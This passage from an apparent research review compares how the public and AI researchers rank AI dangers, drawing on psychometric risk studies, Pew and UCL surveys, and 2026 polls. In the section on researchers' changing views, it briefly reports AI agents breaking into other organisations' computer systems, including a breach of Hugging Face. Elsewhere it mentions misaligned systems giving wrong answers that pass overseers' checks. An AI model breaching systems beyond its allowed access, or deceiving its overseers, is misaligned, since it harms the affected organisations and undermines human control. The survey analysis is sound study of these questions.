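If dread matters more than likelihood, the public should rate loss of control as riskier than job losses but job losses as more likely. The public's ratings fit this pattern, although the difference in risk, 57 against 49, is small enough to be due to chance. The result for warfare is clearer, because the public thought it less likely than job losses but rated its risk 18 points higher.

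Extinction is an exception. The public rated it as slightly less risky than losing many jobs, although it is the most catastrophic and most fatal item on the list. Experts gave it a lower risk score than AI writing scientific articles, though with 25 raters per statement that comparison means little. People were asked about the risk to them personally, so perhaps they scored extinction lower because they thought it was unlikely. Likelihood and risk scores had almost no correlation across all 71 statements in either group (0.04 for experts and 0.15 for the public), which seems to count against this explanation. But many of the statements rated most likely describe harmless things, such as AI helping with tasks, and these would hide any tendency to give unlikely dangers lower risk scores.

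In the 1979 study, experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths very closely. No death tolls exist for the AI developments, and how risky the experts thought a development was had almost no correlation with how likely they thought it was. Instead, the developments they rated as riskier tended to be those they rated as less beneficial. That correlation was −0.53 across the statements, practically the same as the public's −0.52, as one would expect from the nanotechnology study.

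The results also give some support to Sjöberg's exception for risks that experts manage themselves. The experts rated the risk of loss of control, which AI academics might feel is their job to prevent, 13 points lower than the public did. They rated job losses, which are more a matter for employers and governments, nearly the same as the public did, and criminal misuse 9 points higher. All three differences are within the margin of error, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

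The two groups agreed about how likely and how risky job losses were, but not about whether they would be bad. The public gave the destruction of many jobs a value of −34, while the experts gave it 3, which is roughly neutral. Some experts may have been thinking of higher productivity, or of tedious work that nobody would miss. They also seem to have had less reason to fear for their own careers, since they gave that threat a risk score of −13. The public, too, saw much less risk in AI threatening their own professional future than in AI destroying jobs generally. These two views are compatible, since "many jobs" can be far fewer than half, but people will express more worry in a survey about "jobs" than in one about "your job".

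### Why the experts viewed AI more favourably

Brauner and colleagues also averaged each participant's answers over the 15 statements to compare people instead of statements. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30, so an expert who sees more risk in AI than other experts do may still see about as much benefit.

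Part of both correlations comes from the random draw of statements. Someone who drew warfare, crime and surveillance among their 15 statements would report high risk and low benefit, whatever they thought of AI in general. But the draw worked the same way in both groups, so it cannot easily explain why the public's correlation is twice as strong. The simplest explanation is that lay people rely more on one overall good or bad feeling about AI, as the experiments on the affect heuristic would suggest. Some of the public's scores do seem to reflect general unease. For example, the public rated AI *creating* many jobs as riskier (29) than AI threatening one's own career (15).

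The researchers then used regression to find out how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgment. With the scores divided by 100, the equation that best fits the experts is

value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

and the one that best fits the public is

value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The public thus gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it about a third. It would be natural to conclude that the public likes AI less because it cares more about risk. To check, we can put the public's average ratings (risk 0.347, benefit −0.052) into the experts' equation:

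−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20

Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives about the public's actual average value, −0.197. An expert who saw as much risk and as little benefit in AI as the average member of the public would therefore like it just as little. The reverse calculation, with the experts' ratings in the public's equation, gives about 0.00, slightly higher than the experts' actual −0.04. So the gap in average value comes from the two groups' different ratings of risk and benefit. Their different weights do not add to it, partly because the experts' equation has a lower constant.

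The same equations show which ratings matter more. The groups' average benefit ratings differ by 0.205 and their risk ratings by 0.154. In the experts' equation, the difference in benefit accounts for 0.205 × 0.623 ≈ 0.13 of the gap in value, and the difference in risk for only 0.154 × 0.195 ≈ 0.03. With the public's weights the figures are about 0.14 and 0.06. Either way, at least 70% of the disagreement over whether these developments are good or bad comes from disagreement over how useful they are. An expert who wants to win over the public by proving that AI is safe may be addressing the smaller part of the problem. (This assumes that risk and benefit ratings really cause the overall judgment. If an overall feeling causes all three, the split means much less.)

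The difference in weights is also less certain than it looks. When Brauner and colleagues ran the regression across statements instead of people, risk had almost the same weight for experts (−0.48) as for the public (−0.50).

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, covers only the public sample. It reports that perceived risk and benefit together explain 96.4% of the variation in average value across the 71 statements, and that expected likelihood has no significant relation to average value. The 96.4% figure is so high partly because people answered the questions about each statement one after another, each on a single scale, and because averaging over about 230 people removed most of the noise. The result for likelihood still suggests that people can think a development very bad without thinking it probable, so a poll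 question about which outcome would be worst should not produce the same ranking as one about which is most likely.

### Dread and novelty measured directly

Neither paper measured dread, novelty or controllability, so they can show which dangers seem risky but not which qualities make them seem so. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) measured these qualities. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated the overall risk, from 1 to 7, of seven digital hazards: malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of login details, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images or video. They then scored each hazard on nine scales similar to the classic ones. Five of the scales made up a "dread" score, and the other four made up an "unknown" score.

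Generative AI was the least familiar and most uncertain of the seven hazards, and the only one in the high-dread, high-unknown corner of the map. In the textbook account, nuclear power falls in this corner, and hazards there should alarm people most. Yet participants rated generative AI and browsing the internet as the two least risky hazards. They rated malware and the two kinds of theft, which they understood fairly well, as the riskiest.

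The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the theory, because malware and identity theft are harmful by definition, while generative AI and web browsers are everyday tools. The questionnaire defined generative AI by what it can make and named ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples, without mentioning any harm. The ratings might have been very different if the questions had been about "criminals using generative AI" or "AI that nobody can switch off".

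Carbone and colleagues also calculated correlations across people for each hazard. For all seven hazards, people who felt more dread also saw more risk. The correlations between perceived risk and the unknown score were generally weak, and some were not statistically significant. Together with the 2013 replication, this is fairly good evidence that AI does not alarm people merely by being new and hard to understand.

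A much larger data set gives similar results. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the nine classic qualities. These ratings explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. A single component, which combines dread with fatality and has a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, accounted for most of this. There was no clearly separate "unknown" factor, because ratings of how new and how well known a hazard is were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second. With so many hazards, the familiar two-factor map looks like an oversimplification.

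To find out what the nine qualities leave out, Hussain and colleagues then added a model trained on free associations, the words that come to mind when people hear another word. This raised the share of variation explained from 82% to 91%. They attribute the improvement mainly to the feelings a word evokes and to how common the word is. If that applies to AI, the phrases "rogue AI" and "loss of control" may get different risk ratings even from someone who thinks they mean the same thing.

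Lack of control deserves separate treatment because it defines the worst cases of misalignment, though most researchers count it as part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, confirmed that catastrophe, dread and fatality go together, but for half of the hazards it covered, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. A person could therefore think that nobody can control AI without feeling the gut dread that usually goes with high risk ratings.

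Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied which AI failures people notice. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, they showed 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that come from its developers' earlier choices, such as careless data collection. The kind of misalignment Shah and colleagues describe, where a system gives wrong answers that pass its overseers' checks, would be even harder to notice.

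Most other research in this area concerns AI built for particular tasks. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covers 64 such studies, mainly from Asia and North America. In their paper on the public, Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk of this kind of AI, and privacy concerns were associated with higher perceived risk. The familiarity finding seems to contradict the weak effect of the unknown score, but familiarity may be a result of low perceived risk as well as a cause, because people who like a technology are also more likely to use it and become familiar with it.

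### Different kinds of worrier

All these averages hide large differences among people. To describe them, several researchers have used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, used it to divide 2,700 Americans into five groups by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* applies it to the answers of 5,255 Americans to nine questions in a Pew Research Center survey, and finds four groups:

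- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%)
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%)
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%)
- AI Ambivalent (10.6%)

The number of groups depends on the questions and on when the researchers decide to stop splitting, so these labels don't show that people fall into naturally distinct groups. In the Italian study, Carbone and colleagues also settled on four types. One felt high dread but thought the hazards were well understood, another felt little dread, and a third scored high on both dread and the unknown. The types overlap, scoring 0.10 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, where distinct groups should score near 1.

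*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* found that groups more concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk or drugged driving, phone use at the wheel and other road hazards as more serious problems in their area. Speeding has nothing to do with AI, so a good part of the difference in concern between groups must come from something more general. The paper's explanation is that people have worldviews that make them see many kinds of hazard as threatening. Another possibility is that some people choose the strong end of any scale, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

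As with older hazards, a danger's perceived features may explain why the average person ranks warfare above job losses, but they explain much less about why one person worries about AI and another does not.

### Where the three dangers fall on the classic scales

None of these studies had people rate misalignment, misuse and displacement separately on the nine classic qualities, so the first nine rows of the table below are inferences from what each danger involves. The last two rows are measured. They show where each danger ranks by perceived risk among the 71 statements in the study by Brauner and colleagues, with 1 being the riskiest. The statements used are "can no longer be controlled by humans" for misalignment, "is misused by criminals" for misuse and "destroys many jobs" for displacement.

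| | Misalignment | Misuse | Displacement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary? | No | No, for the victims | Mostly not | Inferred |
| Timing of harm | Probably delayed | Often immediate | Gradual | Inferred |
| Known to those exposed? | Poorly | Well for fraud, poorly for weapons | Well | Inferred |
| Known to science? | Poorly | Fairly well | Fairly well | Inferred |
| Can skill or care avert it? | Hardly, for an individual | Partly | Partly | Inferred |
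| New or old? | New | Old crimes, new tools | Old | Inferred |
| Kills many at once? | In the worst case | Weapons could; fraud does not | No | Inferred |
| Gut dread | High | Medium to high | Low to medium | Inferred |
| Likely to be fatal? | In the worst case | For weapons | Seldom | Inferred |
| Rank by risk, public | 8 | 1 | 18 | Measured |
| Rank by risk, experts | 18 | 1 | 16 | Measured |

If dread alone drives perceived risk, the table implies that the public will rank misalignment first, misuse second and displacement last. But misalignment also scores highest on the unknown qualities, so the prediction also depends on whether those qualities raise perceived risk, lower it or have no effect.

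The figures from the 2013 replication can show the size of this effect. The average score was 35, rising by 4.4 for each step of dread and falling by 4.5 for each step of the unknown factor. In an invented example that is consistent with the table, misalignment is two steps above average on both factors, misuse is one step above average on dread and average on the unknown factor, and displacement is one step below average on both.

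| | Dread only | Dread and unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 35 + 8.8 = 43.8 | 43.8 − 9.0 = 34.8 |
| Misuse | 35 + 4.4 = 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Displacement | 35 − 4.4 = 30.6 | 30.6 + 4.5 = 35.1 |

Ranking the dangers by dread alone puts misalignment first by a clear margin. If obscurity also lowers perceived risk, misuse comes first, and misalignment and displacement are nearly level. If that effect is somewhat weaker than it was in 2013, the order is misuse, misalignment, displacement, which matches the German public's ranking.

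That order is the best prediction for the public's average ratings of perceived risk. The least certain part is which danger comes first, because "misuse" ranges from fake invoices to engineered viruses, and people should rate it lower in a survey that mentions only fraud than in one that mentions weapons. The most certain part is that displacement should not come first. If it comes first in an opinion poll, as it might when the question is about worry or likelihood, either the respondents are judging something other than risk in the psychometric sense, or the theory doesn't apply to AI.

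## Surveys that put the same questions to AI researchers and the public

Opinion surveys have larger samples than the German rating study and more direct questions about what worries people. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions.

### How Pew found its experts

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. To take part, they had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so a Pew "AI expert" may never have built an AI system.

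Pew took the public sample from a standing panel, which it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It could not weight the experts' answers this way, because nobody has reliable figures on who AI experts are. The expert percentages therefore describe only the 1,013 people who replied.

The experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI in general. Among the experts, 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts.

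### Jobs, misinformation and bias

The gap looks quite different when people rate particular worries. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same report, McClain and colleagues give the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned about seven possible problems. These are four of them:

| Extremely or very concerned about… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
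| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

The public was also more concerned than the experts about AI being used to impersonate people and about misuse of personal data, but about two-thirds of the experts were highly concerned about impersonation and 60% about data misuse. About half or more of each group was highly concerned about the remaining item, people not understanding what AI can do.

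The gap between the experts and the public was by far the largest on jobs, at 31 percentage points. More American adults were highly concerned about inaccurate information, impersonation and data misuse than about job losses, and jobs came last of the seven issues among the experts. This fits the theory of dread, which predicts that neither group would put job losses first, although Pew asked about concern, not risk.

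Part of the gap comes from different forecasts. McClain and colleagues report that 64% of the public in Pew's survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But in the German study, both groups thought it about equally likely that AI would destroy many jobs. The wording of the questions may explain why the two studies differ. An expert who thinks AI will destroy many jobs and create just as many would agree with the German statement but would not tell Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs.

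Whether the public expected more job losses than the experts did depended on the occupation. About three-quarters of each group foresaw fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more foresaw fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public. They were also more likely to think AI would do a better job than humans of driving people around (51% to 19%).

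Different forecasts probably explain only part of the gap in concern about job losses. Nearly as many of the public were highly concerned about job losses (56%) as expected fewer jobs (64%), but the difference was larger among the experts (25% against 39%). The people who were concerned may not be the same people who expected fewer jobs, but experts who expect losses seem less troubled by them than members of the public who do. Experts also have less reason to be troubled, because 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

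The two groups had similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (59% and 55%).

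The experts disagreed more with one another than with the public about how much to trust companies. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in them, compared with 39% of experts in business. This fits Sjöberg's exception for risk managers, though people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for one.

None of the seven worries Pew asked about involved AI escaping human control or pursuing goals that nobody intended. The results are good evidence of opinions on displacement and some kinds of misuse, but they contain very little about misalignment.

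### Researchers worldwide and the British public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader survey from University College London. The team collected the names of everyone who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those emailed. They worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

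O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers several questions from earlier British surveys, which let them compare the researchers' answers with those of the UK public. One question, from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, listed ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

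Disinformation and cybercrime are both forms of misuse, and criminal misuse also came first for both groups in the German study. Job losses were not in either group's top three. But this agreement is limited evidence, because the researchers chose from a list written for a public survey and could not add worries of their own.

The groups were much further apart on benefits. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. In the German data, too, the two groups disagreed more about AI's usefulness than about its risks.

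Researchers who expect large benefits from AI may still think discussing its risks matters more. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the survey, lists among its main findings that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

### One worry each

The London team also asked the researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. A total of 3,718 people wrote something. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, including these:

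| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

"Misuse" has an unusual meaning here because it includes using AI carelessly or for the wrong task. But the example O'Donovan and colleagues give is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific case, so it was often unclear whether they had intentional harm in mind.

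The order also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Misalignment is spread over several categories (alignment and control, existential risk, and disempowerment), which together come to at most 8.4%, slightly more than the jobs category. Deliberate misuse is also spread over several (malicious use, misinformation, manipulation and fraud), which add up to at most 22.2%, though not all misinformation is deliberate. Both totals may be too high because one answer could go into up to three categories. With these broader groups, misuse comes first by a wide margin, and misalignment and displacement are nearly level. The order of the three dangers is much the same in the German public's ratings of perceived risk.

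O'Donovan and colleagues highlight the 3% for existential risk, which they see as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers. The result shows that extinction is not the first thing most AI researchers think of when asked about their worries, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is unlikely.

Suppose 1,000 researchers all agree with Ruth, the bookkeeper. She gave misalignment a 5% chance and thought it the most severe and most urgent danger, but she worried most about misuse. If the London team asked these researchers for their greatest worry, 0% would name misalignment.

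A question that allows only one worry also gives low figures for the other risks. In Pew's survey, 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, but only 7.1% of the London researchers named jobs. For false information, the figures are 70% and 8.8%. The samples and wording differ, but the type of question probably accounts for much of the gap. If the ratios are similar for existential risk, the 3.4% who named it would correspond to between 12% and 27% who would be highly concerned. This is a rough guess, partly because people who fear extinction may be more likely than others to name it as their main worry.

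The free-text answers are equally weak evidence that many researchers do give existential risk a substantial probability. Finding out whether they do requires asking them for probabilities, but O'Donovan and colleagues think this is a poor way to learn what researchers believe.

The researchers' answers differed somewhat depending on their beliefs about AI's future. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The questionnaire did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

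In the survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits Sjöberg's rule about risk managers. But Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in academia. Industry researchers apparently do not find this danger easier to dismiss than academics do, although the whole survey had only about 126 answers naming existential risk, so a moderate difference would be hard to detect.

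### High risk and high benefit together

Averages can make researchers look less worried than they are, because someone who sees large risks and even larger benefits will say that the benefits win. Bao and colleagues, who also divided the American public into groups by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a public sample. O'Donovan and colleagues give the results:

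| | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambivalent" respondents see both high risks and high benefits. They were the largest group among the scientists, and about twice as common among scientists as among the public.

The groups' names suggest that the sceptical group saw high risk and little benefit, and the positive group the reverse. If so, about 50% of the scientists (ambivalent plus sceptical) and 47% of the public saw high risk, while about 62% of the scientists (ambivalent plus positive) and only 26% of the public saw high benefit. On this reading, the scientists were about as likely as the public to think AI very risky, but much more likely to think it very useful.

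If people relied on the affect heuristic, we would expect few of them to be ambivalent. The larger ambivalent group among scientists therefore fits the German finding that perceived risk and benefit were less closely linked among experts than among the public. Experts' knowledge may let them judge the two separately. Alternatively, people who work on a technology may feel obliged to believe it is useful, whatever they think of its dangers.

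### What the mismatches do to the comparisons

Pew's two surveys are fairly comparable because both groups lived in the same country and answered within three months of each other. The London study compares researchers from 92 countries, surveyed in 2024, with the British public, surveyed in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading this comparison too precisely, but they found no substantial differences on the major issues between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

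The difference in dates is harder to check. Public opinion can move quickly. In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2022 to about half in 2023, then hardly changed by August 2024. A shift of similar size in British opinion would change the 30-point gap over benefits and risks but not close it.

Another distortion comes from people who have no opinion. The London team asked whether AI companies should have to get explicit permission from creators before training their models on text or images. About 46% of the researchers said yes, compared with 37% of the UK public, so the researchers seem stricter. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without these people, the figures are

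researchers: 46 ÷ 95 ≈ 48%

public: 37 ÷ 75 ≈ 49%

and the gap disappears. The same correction makes little difference to Pew's question about personal benefit. Among those with an opinion, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected AI to benefit them, a gap of 48 points instead of 52.

As in the older studies, the experts sampled differ from the public in more than expertise. In the London survey, 71% of the researchers had doctorates and 81% were men, and in both of Pew's samples men were more enthusiastic about AI than women. The published percentages are not adjusted for this. Most of the researchers on the London team's mailing list did not reply, nor did most of the scientists Bao and colleagues contacted, and those who replied may have had stronger views than the rest.

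These flaws make any single percentage unreliable, but they are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern. Pew, the London team, and Bao and colleagues found their experts in different ways and compared them with different public samples, yet in all three cases the experts were far more positive about AI's benefits than the public. Where people could choose or rate particular harms, the two groups shared many of their leading worries.

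### Whether researchers have changed their minds since 2024

These results date from a time when AI systems were much weaker. The London survey closed in July 2024, before OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

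By late 2026 that kind of doubt seems to have become rarer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that academics used to avoid predictions because their field had a reputation for overpromising. Now, the researcher says, it is very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do for a long time. Some of the researcher's colleagues say AI will soon surpass people at every mental task, but seem to live as before.

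This is one person's impression, but it suggests that researchers' forecasts may have changed more than their feelings. The London data are consistent with this. Even among the researchers who thought AGI inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. If every researcher thought AGI inevitable and answered as this group did, misalignment would still be far from the most common answer.

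Loss of control was a mostly hypothetical danger until the summer of 2026, when AI agents run by several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. One of them, from OpenAI, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A vivid example should make the danger come to mind more easily for both researchers and the public.

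That July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the number later reached 1,386. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

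The 1,386 insiders who signed the statement want the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement is not a poll, and signing it was not a vote to slow down. Some signers do go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps make the possible need for coordination widely known. A signature could mean either of these things or something in between.

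We also cannot infer from the number of signatures what share of AI company employees agree. These companies have many thousands of employees, and those who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or disliked petitions. Signing was probably easier for people whose chief executive had signed. The increase from 1,171 to 1,386 signatures may reflect publicity rather than changing opinions.

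The statement still counts against a strict version of Sjöberg's rule, because more than a thousand people who build AI, including several who run the companies, say in public that they may lose control of it. The signers are asking for tools that could one day slow their own work, so they probably aren't giving the warning just to advertise how powerful the companies' products are, as a cynic might suggest.

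A survey would be better evidence than a petition. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The figure deserves little weight without details of the sample and the exact question. It would suggest that serious unease about the pace of AI has spread well beyond safety specialists if the respondents were ordinary AI researchers like those in the London survey, but it would be unsurprising if most of them were safety specialists.

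Even with those details, a change since 2024 would be hard to measure. The closest question in the London survey was whether AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". Someone who disagreed with that in 2024 might still have been happy with the pace at the time, so a majority for slowing down in 2026 could result from the different question as well as from a change in opinion.

Taken at face value, the figure would put researchers close to the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently.

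## How wording, news and arguments change the public's order

Wording matters even more when a poll is used to rank dangers. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University released a national poll in which 73% of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac also asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Someone who saw only the 73% might think that Americans fear rogue AI most, although more of them chose misuse when they had to compare the two.

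### Widespread concern and greatest concern

The two results are compatible. Even if everyone who chose the agents was also concerned about human survival, 40% of adults (73 − 33) were concerned but did not choose the agents, which is more than half of those concerned.

One reason is that the survival question also covers misuse. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an Our World in Data article (Roser, 2026), gives the wording as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help would threaten human survival too. The wording also makes it easy to express concern, because people can be concerned about what AI "could potentially" do without thinking it likely. Of the 73 percentage points, 35 come from people who were only "somewhat" concerned.

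A survey's format would affect the public's ranking even if its wording were perfect. For example, suppose 100 hypothetical people in three groups score their concern about each danger from 0 to 10.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 people | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 people | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Share scoring it 6 or more | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share scoring it highest | 50% | 30% | 20% |

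If a pollster asks about each danger separately and counts a score of 6 or more as "concerned", displacement ranks first, then misalignment, then misuse. If the pollster asks for each person's greatest concern, the order reverses. Asked to choose between misuse and misalignment, people choose misuse by 70 to 30, even though fewer of them count as concerned about it. Separate questions show how many people are concerned about each danger, while a forced choice shows which one concerns them most.

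Asking people to rate each danger separately can also fail to produce a ranking, because most people say that most things matter. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll published that October. About 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workforce, so misalignment and job displacement rank about equally on this measure. But Ron Theusch, a truck driver the reporters interviewed, readily put job losses first among his worries, including the loss of his own job.

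CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports on a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but at least one other worry about AI models was more common.

### AI compared with other problems

Even when many people rate a danger highly on its own, few may choose it as a top issue over prices, crime or health care. Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. About 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues.

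Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but a quarter thought so and did not list AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no connection with treating AI as a political priority. Perhaps people say "likely" to a pollster without believing it firmly enough to act on it, or perhaps they name the issues on which they think politicians can do something soon.

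AI ranks much higher in the yearly fears survey by Chapman University in California. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports the latest results, collected nationwide in the spring. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and AI replacing people at work was well below that, though still in the top 25. The gap between the last two is another effect of wording, since mass displacement of workers would be one of the main ways for AI to hurt the economy.

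The Chapman results do not conflict with Jain's, because Chapman measures how much things frighten people. A voter can be very frightened of AI and still care more about two other issues when voting.

Dangers can also be ranked by how well messages about them move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Such a test cannot fully separate the effect of a theme from the quality of the messages about it, so a better message about extinction might have been more effective.

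Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilising the public to demand regulation of AI. That gives Trippenbach a stake in the subject, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their own experience would have suggested the opposite result. The Future of Life Institute has a more direct stake in its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, because the institute campaigned for a pause in AI development. Sponsors can influence a ranking without falsifying anything, by choosing which dangers to ask about and what people read just before they answer.

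### Jobs in general and one's own job

The share of people who worry about AI taking jobs depends heavily on whose jobs the question is about. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults from 16 to 29 April 2026 for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Among the public, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Among workers, 69% worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% worried about AI replacing their own job.

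American figures are similar. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on two national surveys, found that 29% of respondents in February and March were worried they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Another 41% were not worried and the other 30% did not work, so about 41% of those with jobs were worried (29 ÷ 70). In June and July, 58% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on employment and jobs over the next ten years.

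The German public made the same distinction, which may have little to do with jobs themselves. People may see themselves as less vulnerable than others. In the King's College survey, 60% of people thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own.

The British public was selective about which forecasts of AI's effect on jobs it agreed with. Amodei, of Anthropic, had predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 56% agreed. Only 25% agreed with a World Economic Forum prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030.

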